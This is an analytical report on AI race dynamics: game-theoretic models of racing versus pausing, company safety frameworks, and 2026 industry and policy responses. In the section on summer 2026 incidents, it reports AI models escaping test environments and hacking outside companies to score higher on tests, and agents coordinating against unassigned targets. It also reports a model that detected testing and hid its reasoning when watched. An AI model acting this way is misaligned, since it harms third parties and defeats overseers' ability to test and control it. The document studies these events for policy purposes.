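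Supporters of racing reply that safety research needs more capable models, both to study and to help with the work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be partly true, but better models won't do much to speed up legislation or talks between governments. Tests that show a system is dangerous are also of little use if competition prevents the developer from stopping.

Counting these dangers doesn't end the prisoner's dilemma in their table, because a country still scores 4 for racing alone and 3 for mutual restraint. But the table lowers the payoff only when both countries race, even though a country racing alone would run many of the same risks. If they had also lowered the payoff for racing alone, as Abraham and colleagues do, they could have reached a coordination game without questioning the winner's advantage.

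Some writers question whether winning the race would bring dominance. A small lead may not be enough to defeat a rival whose AI is only slightly less capable. Military strength also depends on having large numbers of weapons, and AI may not be able to build factories quickly. Spies could steal the leading model. In 2025, AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would stop the most capable state attackers. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) adds that several parties might reach advanced AI at about the same time or discover the same methods independently.

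In the essays collected by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon doubts that AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent. A country planning to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons could never test the plan under real conditions, and the enemy could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or find other ways to deliver them. A country with a far stronger economy and army still couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

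The main reply is that AI may soon speed up AI research, turning a lead of a few months into an enormous one. Rendall and colleagues think this may already be starting, given how much AI engineering coding agents do. AI might also help the leader protect its models from theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would make loss of control more likely, and that no country would have the advantage if control were lost. This weakens the case for racing, but the winner might still keep control.

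A winner would also have to decide what to do with its lead. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* challenges supporters of racing to say what happens after the United States reaches AGI a year or two before China. If the United States stands by while China catches up, it has gained little lasting security. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as enough superiority to achieve complete world domination. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that supporters of racing usually avoid this term, and that Amodei has written of "robust military superiority" instead. That aim is more modest, but it requires a country to keep its lead for as long as the rivalry lasts.

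In Tan's example, only very strong doubts about the winner's advantage would stop the race. If the follower got 20% of the prize, countries would still race to deploy once AGI was worth more than 2.4. With AGI worth 10, the follower would have to get about 43% for the race to stop. In the example from Abraham and colleagues, a smaller change can be enough. Raising the runner-up's payoff from 0 to 5 lowers the disaster cost needed for a coordination game from 3 to 1.5. In both models, governments act on what they believe about the prize, so a mistaken belief that the winner takes everything can keep the race going.

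In the same collection, Sarah Kreps defends moving quickly for a different reason. Kreps thinks the most dangerous period comes before AGI arrives, when governments can't tell how far their rivals have got and may assume the worst. A faster race in which they could see each other's progress would shorten that period, and AGI might then help them predict how a crisis would develop. Brundage expects speed to make developers cut corners on safety, and Kreps's argument, which is mainly about war, does little to answer that concern. The argument also depends on openness, and Kreps accepts that a country may put itself at a disadvantage if it reveals its progress while its rival stays secretive.

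## How being ahead, level or behind changes the choice

Tan's model assumes two evenly matched countries, so it can't show whether the leader or the country behind has more reason to hold back. An older model allows for unequal rivals, and in it, close races are the most dangerous.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins without a disaster, where e is the enmity between the teams, so when e is 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

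If both teams know the gap between them, the laggard can win only by undercutting the leader's safety level by more than that gap. The leader has to cut its own safety just far enough to make this not worth doing:

leader's safety level = capability gap ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.8 ahead runs a 20% risk of disaster, while a leader that is only 0.1 ahead runs a 90% risk.

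So it can be dangerous for rivals to know how close they are. The formulas from Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1, capabilities between 0 and 2 | Enmity 0.5, capabilities between 0 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

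A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, but weak teams rarely win if capabilities vary widely. Teams that know each other's capabilities also take large risks when they are both strong but closely matched. In the last column, where the teams are less hostile and differ less in capability, knowing both capabilities is safer than knowing only their own.

The team with the highest score always wins in this model, which makes cutting corners unusually tempting. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck affect who wins. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. In their main simulation, where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, openness about capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only if a lead of 0.1 gives more than about a 65% chance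 of winning. In less decisive races, openness is safer because laggards learn they are too far behind to compete.

The historical examples from Emery-Xu and colleagues fit this only loosely. In 1957 the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and knew that the Soviet Union had 4. The researchers blame Soviet secrecy for the rush, but the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, after it had learned that it was ahead.

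The atomic bomb is a better example of how a race becomes more dangerous as competitors begin to see when it will end. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the American government could predict roughly when it would have a bomb, and it spent far more and accepted more risk. But it had also entered the war by then, which would have made it hurry anyway.

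### Four outcomes for a leader and a laggard

The model by Roussel and colleagues is about superintelligence and gives each of two countries a simple choice between pausing and racing. Four variables determine what they do:

- The capability gap combines computing power, research progress and GDP. It is 0 when the countries are level.
- W, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 (the loser does as well as the winner) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
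- C is the cost of losing control of superintelligence, compared with the value of winning safely. If C is 2, a disaster is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When σ is low, the more capable country almost always wins.

Racing improves a country's chance of winning, but a country that wins has a 15% chance of losing control. Pausing carries no risk. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% mainly on Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers. The figure is a reasonable guess, but the researchers were estimating the danger from AI in general, not how much racing adds to it.

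Let P be a country's chance of winning if both countries make the same choice, and let B be 0.15 ÷ σ, the boost from racing. If its rival pauses, a country should pause too when:

C > (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

If its rival races, it should pause only when:

C > (0.85W ÷ 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

Suppose the winner takes everything (W = 1) and uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1). If two countries are level, each has a 50% chance of winning. Both race below the lower threshold, about 1.6, and both pause above the upper threshold, about 8.9. Between the thresholds they are in a coordination game, so the outcome depends on trust.

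If the gap is 0.3, the leader has a 95% chance of winning when both countries make the same choice. Both of its thresholds are then below zero, so it pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard joins the pause only if C is above about 3.9.

| Cost of losing control (C) | Level countries | Gap of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Only the laggard races |
| 2 | Depends on trust | Only the laggard races |
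| 5 | Depends on trust | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

When C is 2, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 5% to 18%. The overall risk of disaster is then about 2.7%, compared with 15% when both countries race, because the laggard still usually loses. The 2.7% figure is probably too low, since the model ends when one country wins and assumes that a losing project can't cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when the loser's work is dangerous too, both countries spend less on safety.

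A gap between two countries can therefore help or hurt the chances of a mutual pause. When C is 5, the gap leads both countries to pause even if they don't trust each other. When C is 2, it rules out a mutual pause that two level countries could have kept if they trusted each other.

Less certainty about how to build superintelligence makes restraint easier. Doubling the uncertainty, σ, to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds for level countries to about 0.8 and 2.2. A smaller winner's advantage, W, also helps. With W at 0.7 and σ at 0.1, the thresholds are 0.8 and 5.9.

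These numbers make a moratorium look easier than it would be, because a country that "pauses" in the model can still win the race, and does so without risk. The model's choice is between careful and hasty development. A moratorium that stopped everyone from building superintelligence would require the leader to give up a 95% chance of winning.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. The countries choose only once, they can't continue development with extra safety work, and they agree on the gap and on how bad a disaster would be. Having more than two countries would probably make a pause harder, while uncertainty about the gap might make it easier.

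They also argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes. This evidence shows that concern has grown, but it doesn't measure how governments compare a disaster with winning, which the model depends on.

### How long a lead lasts

A leader that pauses alone needs to know when its rival will catch up. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, points out that the rival makes progress partly by copying the leader and has less to copy as it gets closer. The leader can therefore pause for longer than the size of its lead suggests. If the rival was following at a steady distance before the pause and getting 80% of its progress from copying, it needs about twice the length of the lead to catch up. In Gan's main example, the leader is six months ahead and can pause for 12 months.

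Gan takes the lead and the catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and uses them to calculate the share of copying, which nobody has measured directly. The scenario is also very pessimistic about safety, with an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. A 12-month pause by the leader alone would cut this to 29%, nearly as low as the 27% from a mutual pause of the same length. Both figures assume that the danger from the laggard's project ends once the leader reaches its goal.

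A mutual pause can last longer, but it becomes harder to police over time. Both countries keep adding chips, so the later a laggard secretly resumed development, the faster it would catch up. It would need 12 months if it resumed at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it resumed two years later. The leader would have to detect the cheating and restart its own programme within that time.

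Gan calculates that, until about month 19, both countries would be willing to pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 32. These dates depend on invented payoffs and on the assumption that a secret breakout is valuable even if it gives only a temporary lead. In the main example, a lagging country that overtook the paused leader would still lose the race once the leader restarted on schedule.

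Rivals that are nearly level have less time to respond. If the laggard had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

### When companies can choose their speed

Most companies can choose a speed between racing and stopping. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can develop at any speed up to a maximum and change it at any time. Safety, which covers alignment research and institutional preparedness, advances at a constant fraction g of that maximum speed. There is no danger while the leading model is level with safety or behind it. Once it gets ahead, a disaster that ends both companies' profits can happen at any time, and the risk may grow as the gap widens.

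Only the leading model creates risk, so a leader that slows down makes everyone safer for as long as it stays ahead. In Tan's comparison, by contrast, the rival deploys its system anyway. A laggard adds no risk until it catches up, so it has no safety reason to slow down.

Let α be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. Let λ be the hazard from racing, which is the yearly rate at which disasters would occur. (If the hazard changes during the race, λ is the constant rate that would make racing equally valuable.) Pacing means advancing at exactly the speed of safety. It is better for both companies than racing when:

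λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

But racing is still the best response to a rival that always races, as long as:

λ ≤ (1 − g)α

The 1 − g in both formulas is the extra speed from racing. If both companies speed up, each gains α from its own progress and loses β because of its rival's. A company whose rival will race anyway loses β whatever it does, so it counts the full α as a reason to race.

Suppose full-speed progress raises a company's profits by 60% a year and lowers its rival's by 40%, and safety advances at half the maximum speed.

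| Yearly hazard from racing | What the companies can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | Racing only |
| 10–30% | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 30% | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

Companies in this example would run almost a 10% risk of disaster every year before pacing became possible, because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that also cared about harm to society would pace more readily. Faster safety research would also lower the two cutoffs, to 2% and 6% if safety advanced at 90% of the maximum speed.

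In the middle range, both companies would prefer to pace, but neither can make this happen alone. A leader that slows down lets its rival catch up. If the rival then paces too, both are safe from then on, but if it keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety. In one of the paper's examples, a leader facing a rival that never slows down gets a payoff of 0.340 from slowing down temporarily and 0.345 from racing without a pause. The companies can also sustain pacing by threatening that if either speeds up, both will race from then on.

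The leader has to decide whether and when to stop. If a laggard is racing to catch up, the leader's best plan may be to let its models get somewhat ahead of safety, then pause until either safety or the laggard catches up. A model that is ahead of safety stays dangerous during a pause. If safety is too far behind, waiting sacrifices so much growth and carries so much risk that the leader never stops. Companies that want to pace their development therefore need to start before their models get far ahead of safety.

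In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a larger lead can make a leader keep racing, but it never makes a racing leader stop. Roussel and colleagues find the opposite because only the final result matters in their model, so a country that is almost certain to win gains little from more speed. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model earn more every day that they are ahead, so a company with a larger lead loses more by letting its rival catch up. This model fits companies selling AI products better, while Roussel and colleagues' model fits governments that care mainly about who gets superintelligence first.

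### Secrecy about internal models

AI companies use their newest models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh's analysis includes a fixed delay between building a model and releasing it, during which the rival can't see the new model. A company that breaks an agreement to pace development can then build a lead before its rival notices. A longer delay makes this lead larger and breaking the agreement more tempting.

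In the example above, suppose that companies discount future profits at 25% a year and that the hazard doesn't depend on how far the leading model is ahead of safety. By the paper's formula, the longest delay that pacing can survive is then about four months if the hazard is 11% a year, eight months if it is 12%, and more than three and a half years if it is 20%. Below 10%, companies wouldn't pace even if they could see everything. Above 30%, they could pace however long the delay was.

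Secrecy therefore matters most when the companies only slightly prefer pacing to racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, could work inside companies and report on progress before release. Fudenberg and Koh also assume in their model that an unreleased system can't cause a disaster. If one could, for example by escaping its developer's control, secrecy would also hide some of the danger.

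The same two economists study slow detection in another model, in which a company that stops can never restart. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find that if news of a stop travels too slowly, each company may keep racing because its rival won't react in time. Endless racing can sustain itself if the average delay before a rival notices is longer than:

(λ − α + β) ÷ rα

In their example, with a discount rate r of 10%, an α of 0.5, a β of 0.25 and a hazard of 1 a year (a 63% chance of disaster in the first year), the delay has to be longer than 15 years. So slow detection alone is a weak excuse for racing when the danger is that extreme.

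Agreeing to stop is harder when companies suspect that their rivals will never stop. If each company sees only an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop, then with the same numbers they could still agree to stop on the same day, provided that detecting a stop takes more than about 2.3 years on average. If detection is faster, this agreement fails because each company would rather keep going until it sees proof that the other has stopped. It makes sense for one company to stop first and expect a willing rival to follow only if the average delay is below about seven months.

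A small increase in transparency could therefore make things worse even though a larger one would help, but only when trust is very low. In this example, the problem disappears once each company thinks there is more than about a 12% chance that the other is willing to stop.

These results are compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' warning against knowing too much about rivals' capabilities. In their model, teams learn how capable their rivals are and then choose a safety level once, so they can't reward restraint or respond to cheating. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can do both, but only if they know whether a rival is speeding up or slowing down. An inspector could in principle confirm that a company was keeping to an agreed speed without revealing how advanced its models were, but it would be hard to check the speed without learning something about the models.

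### What each position implies

A country with a clear lead can usually slow down for a while without losing its lead, and its restraint does the most good because its models are the most advanced. It has less reason to slow down if its income depends on staying ahead. A long pause or a very slow pace also eventually lets the country behind it overtake it.

The laggard is harder to persuade not to race. In Roussel and colleagues' example, it races unless a disaster would be about four times as bad as winning would be good. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, it races until it catches up. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) are more optimistic in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where they find that a laggard doesn't use a risky technology before catching up if it is not very capable or the rivals are only moderately hostile. In their model, countries can wait until they learn to make the technology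 safer.

A leader that wants a laggard to hold back may have to offer it something. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest sharing technology with weak laggards or paying them to stay out of the race. The leader would have to offer the least while the laggard was far behind, but sharing the wrong technology would shorten its lead.

Rivals that are nearly level are in the most dangerous position if they don't trust each other, because a small cut in safety could decide who wins and neither has much time to respond if the other cheats. But neither has to accept permanent second place to stop, so they may need reliable monitoring more than compensation.

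These choices depend on where each party thinks it stands. A government that compares its own secret models with its rival's public ones will tend to overestimate its lead. It might slow down because it feels safe, then start to race when it discovers that its rival is almost level.

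## What AI companies have decided

The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can change speed at any moment, but real developers have written down some of their decisions in advance, in safety frameworks that list dangerous AI capabilities and the safeguards each one requires.

### How capability thresholds work

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the High threshold if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous. OpenAI must then have safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it could open up new routes to severe harm. OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too, even if it does not plan to release the model. A group of senior staff reviews the safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership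 makes the final decision.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last revised on July 8, has four thresholds. Two are for AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons, and one is for AI that could sabotage the organizations relying on it. The fourth is for AI that automates research, and Anthropic would consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI had roughly doubled the rate of AI progress.

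Anthropic may be close to that last threshold. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated in November 2026 that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of AI itself. The estimate doesn't settle whether Anthropic has reached the threshold, because the threshold covers AI capabilities as a whole and compares progress with the fastest sustained rate achieved without much help from AI.

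Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic states a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. OpenAI requires its safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Anthropic recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that its models won't lead to catastrophe. It uses the term for harms such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, which are much larger than the 50 deaths or injuries in California's SB 53.

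Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low" in August, according to NDTV's *What Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk Have Said About AI 'Doom'*. An outsider can't tell from these words whether the company would go ahead at a risk of 0.1% or 5%. Any number would be hard to defend because the estimates are so uncertain, but without one, each company judges both how large the risk is and how much risk is too much.

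### When a rival is less careful

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, was stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped this commitment on February 24, 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

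A commenter discussing *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* online objected that the old policy had read as an unconditional promise, so making it depend on competitors was a massive change. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, but this does not commit it to pausing.

The current policy includes a few narrower commitments to delay. They apply only to models that cross the automated research threshold.

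| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can |
| The race is close and a competitor is careless | No commitment to delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

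A close race with a careless competitor is the most dangerous of these situations, and probably the most likely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The other two commitments require clear or strong evidence about competitors' unreleased models, which Anthropic usually can't see.

OpenAI's framework, by contrast, describes when the company may relax its rules. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must still keep its safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when it appeared. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its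 own* (2026) paraphrases it as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well", which leaves out the conditions.

Google DeepMind's safety policy contained a similar reservation in 2025, as Miles Brundage noted. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no AI company could slow down alone unless regulators got involved.

The total risk can grow when companies judge a model by how much risk it adds to what rivals have already created. Suppose one careless company's model brings a 1% chance of catastrophe, and each further careless model adds only 0.2 percentage points because people who want to misuse AI can already use the first one. Five further models would double the risk to 2%. Anthropic requires approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, if this kind of comparison plays a major role in a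 decision to go ahead. It also promises to say publicly when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms.

### The incidents of summer 2026

Between July and September, four companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems. The table combines the list in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* with details from Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

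| Disclosed | Company | What its models did |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI | Escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test |
| July 30 | Anthropic | Hacked three organizations, which Anthropic discovered by reviewing 141,000 test runs |
| August 5 | Meta | Hacked another company after an error in a test's setup gave the model internet access |
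| September 18 | Google | Hacked three companies in May, using guessed passwords or credentials found online |

Nobody was hurt. The models were taking tests of their hacking skills at the time, so the incidents are better evidence of poor containment than of AI systems with major goals of their own. They also show the limits of relying on companies to report their own failures. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, detected the intrusion a week before OpenAI announced it, and Google disclosed its incidents only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them.

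In late July, employees of the leading American AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 people eventually signed. The signatories said competitive pressure prevented any one company from slowing down alone. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

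OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped word the letter. Fist and Khan note that the letter assumes companies are close to automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that being able to slow down would help. They consider the first two uncertain but still support preparing the tools to slow down, because little would be lost if the fears prove exaggerated.

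OpenAI had to apply its own thresholds in August, when it announced that it could not "rule out" that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. On August 7 it paused internal work on Astra until it had stricter security, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. When OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on August 18, its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, was still on hold.

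The threshold made OpenAI pause, but it didn't establish whether the finished model was safe. 80,000 Hours reports that safety testers found Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. But on September 28, OpenAI halted the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns.

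The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it. OpenAI describes the changes as tougher safeguards. But a company that can rewrite its rules just as they start to constrain it could also weaken them.

### Amodei's call to slow down

Two Anthropic employees resigned shortly before Amodei called for a slowdown. Jacob Coxon, a scientist, warned that Anthropic and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control", according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. Jon Benton, who had left a little earlier, said AI companies were underinvesting in safety.

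*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 12, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together against targets nobody had told them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6–12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

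Amodei had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026 they could, so an extra year or two before AI became critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier AI company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
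2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of AI progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Other company heads quickly expressed support. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, chairman of Google DeepMind, said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*.

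*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and general limits on the pace of frontier AI. The speed limit would require a wait of 60–90 days before a new frontier model could help build the next one. The general limits would block the training or release of models that reached certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

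Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company also paused general releases of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse, and barred new frontier models from helping to develop later ones for 14 days, except for safety work.

| Company | What it did or promised | What its leader wanted from others |
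|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Embedded evaluators, the training delay, the pause in releases and the 14-day wait | The five-part law, joint limits among companies, US talks with China and tighter controls on chip exports |
| OpenAI | Embedded evaluators and several temporary pauses | Federal safety requirements for frontier AI |
| Google DeepMind | Support in principle | An industry body to test models before release, which could eventually coordinate a slowdown |
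| SpaceXAI | Support in principle | Competitors reviewing each other's models before release |

Anthropic's 14-day wait is between a sixth and a quarter of what Amodei wants the law to require. The six-week delay is much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had said would greatly reduce the risk. The company therefore accepts much weaker restraint on its own than it wants everyone to accept together, as one would expect from its argument about competition.

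### Why no company stops alone

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It concedes in its policy that this has not yet happened. The argument depends on four claims, some with much better evidence than others.

The best-supported claim is that rivals would carry on if one company paused. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, after Hassabis had supported a slower pace. According to Axios, about 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so investors would pressure any company that stopped. But OpenAI's pauses show that a company can stop for a few weeks without any promise from its rivals. Nobody has tried a pause of several months, so nobody knows whether rivals would slow down too or use the time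 to overtake.

Rivals would also have to be less careful than the company that stopped. Many company heads seem to believe that their competitors are less careful, and this belief underlies Tan's saviour premium. But models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all broke into outside systems. Amodei calls the other incidents less severe than OpenAI's, but also says that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own. This is weak evidence that any of these companies is much safer than the others.

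Amodei has a different worry about Chinese developers, which is that an authoritarian government might get powerful AI first. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead. A lead that short limits how long they can pause, but it doesn't rule out a pause of a few months.

Another claim is that a company that stopped would lose its influence over the industry. Amodei says Anthropic improves its competitors' behaviour through a "race to the top". He says recruits tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and those companies then take more interest in it. Altman's quick promise to admit evaluators fits this account. A company that stopped for long would also lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals.

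But Amodei concedes that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, makes the same point to argue that Anthropic doesn't need to stay in front. A paused company could also keep selling its existing models and using them for safety research. Amodei calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

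The weakest claim is that Anthropic does more good by improving safety than harm by speeding up the race. Amodei accepts that being ahead "accelerates the field" but says the company's record supports its strategy. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that even its own safety standards are far too low. The evidence can't settle this disagreement because nobody can observe how fast or how safely the industry would have developed without Anthropic.

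Even if all four claims are true, they are only reasons to avoid a long pause, and they don't justify continuing at full speed. Anthropic's six-week delay suggests that a company can exercise some restraint by itself. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Other news may have contributed, but investors evidently didn't punish the company much for waiting.

Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This promise fits poorly with the argument about competition, because less careful rivals would still set the pace of AI development after Anthropic stopped. Mowshowitz adds that Amodei doesn't explain how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong about safety, or why it would then stop.

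### What critics say about the companies' motives

Karpf (2026) accepts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to commercial ambition. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". The November offering raised $81 billion, the most on record.

Altman called it "ill-advised" for OpenAI to go public in 2026, given growing concerns about AI safety. Waiting may have been a small sacrifice for OpenAI. International Business Times Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reports that OpenAI's finance chief had told staff a month earlier that a listing could come as early as 2027. Musk also had a business interest in supporting Amodei's call, since Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres.

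The accusation of self-interest is plausible, but it doesn't show that the proposals are bad. Anthropic announced its training delay after the share sale, when it no longer needed to impress investors for the offering. It also accepted a disadvantage that it could have avoided.

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself. Large companies can afford the lawyers needed to comply with complicated rules, so those rules may keep smaller competitors out. Le Pogam also objected that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but not at all about controlling the officials who could block it. The technology investor David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, also questioned Amodei's motives.

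Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work. Amodei's proposed law would also let states pass stricter rules in most areas, and complying with it wouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. A company mainly trying to protect itself would probably have asked for a law that blocked stricter state rules and shielded compliant companies from lawsuits. These points are a weaker answer to Le Pogam's worry about officials, because the regulator could extend the waiting period.

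Karpf is also sceptical of embedded evaluators. The supervisors inside banks have power because the government puts them there and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators whom a company admits voluntarily have no such backing, and they may hope to get a much better-paid job there. Mowshowitz adds that companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Outsiders can still publish findings that are awkward for a company calling for a slowdown, as METR did when it found that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, but they can't make the company slow down. Amodei proposes making evaluators compulsory by law, which would meet Karpf's main objection if the government also gave them real powers.

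The hardest criticism to answer is that the steps are too small for the danger. In September Amodei thought AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet within 6–12 months. Less than three months later, Anthropic delayed one model by six weeks. Amodei calls this "very substantial" because rivals are so close behind, but that reason concerns how much ground Anthropic could lose, not how long researchers need to make the model safe. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

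### The legal obstacle to slowing down together

Companies that are afraid to slow down alone could agree on a common pace, but competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they offer customers, so Amodei asked the government for antitrust waivers. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Altman replied that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or new laws before starting work on safety.

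Altman is probably right that each company can admit evaluators or improve its security without a waiver. A shared speed limit is much harder to arrange without one. Companies could watch each other and pace themselves without a formal agreement, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but a court might still ask whether they had reached an understanding. A waiting period set by law would avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with each other.

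## What Washington, Beijing and the United Nations have decided

Only a government willing to impose a waiting period can make one law, and American companies would like China to accept the same limit. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments both rejected calls to slow down. Their officials rarely give probabilities, so outsiders must infer their reasoning from speeches, regulations and summit statements. A minister who talks about a rival may be addressing voters or bargaining, so it is useful to compare what governments say with what they do.

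### What Washington fears most

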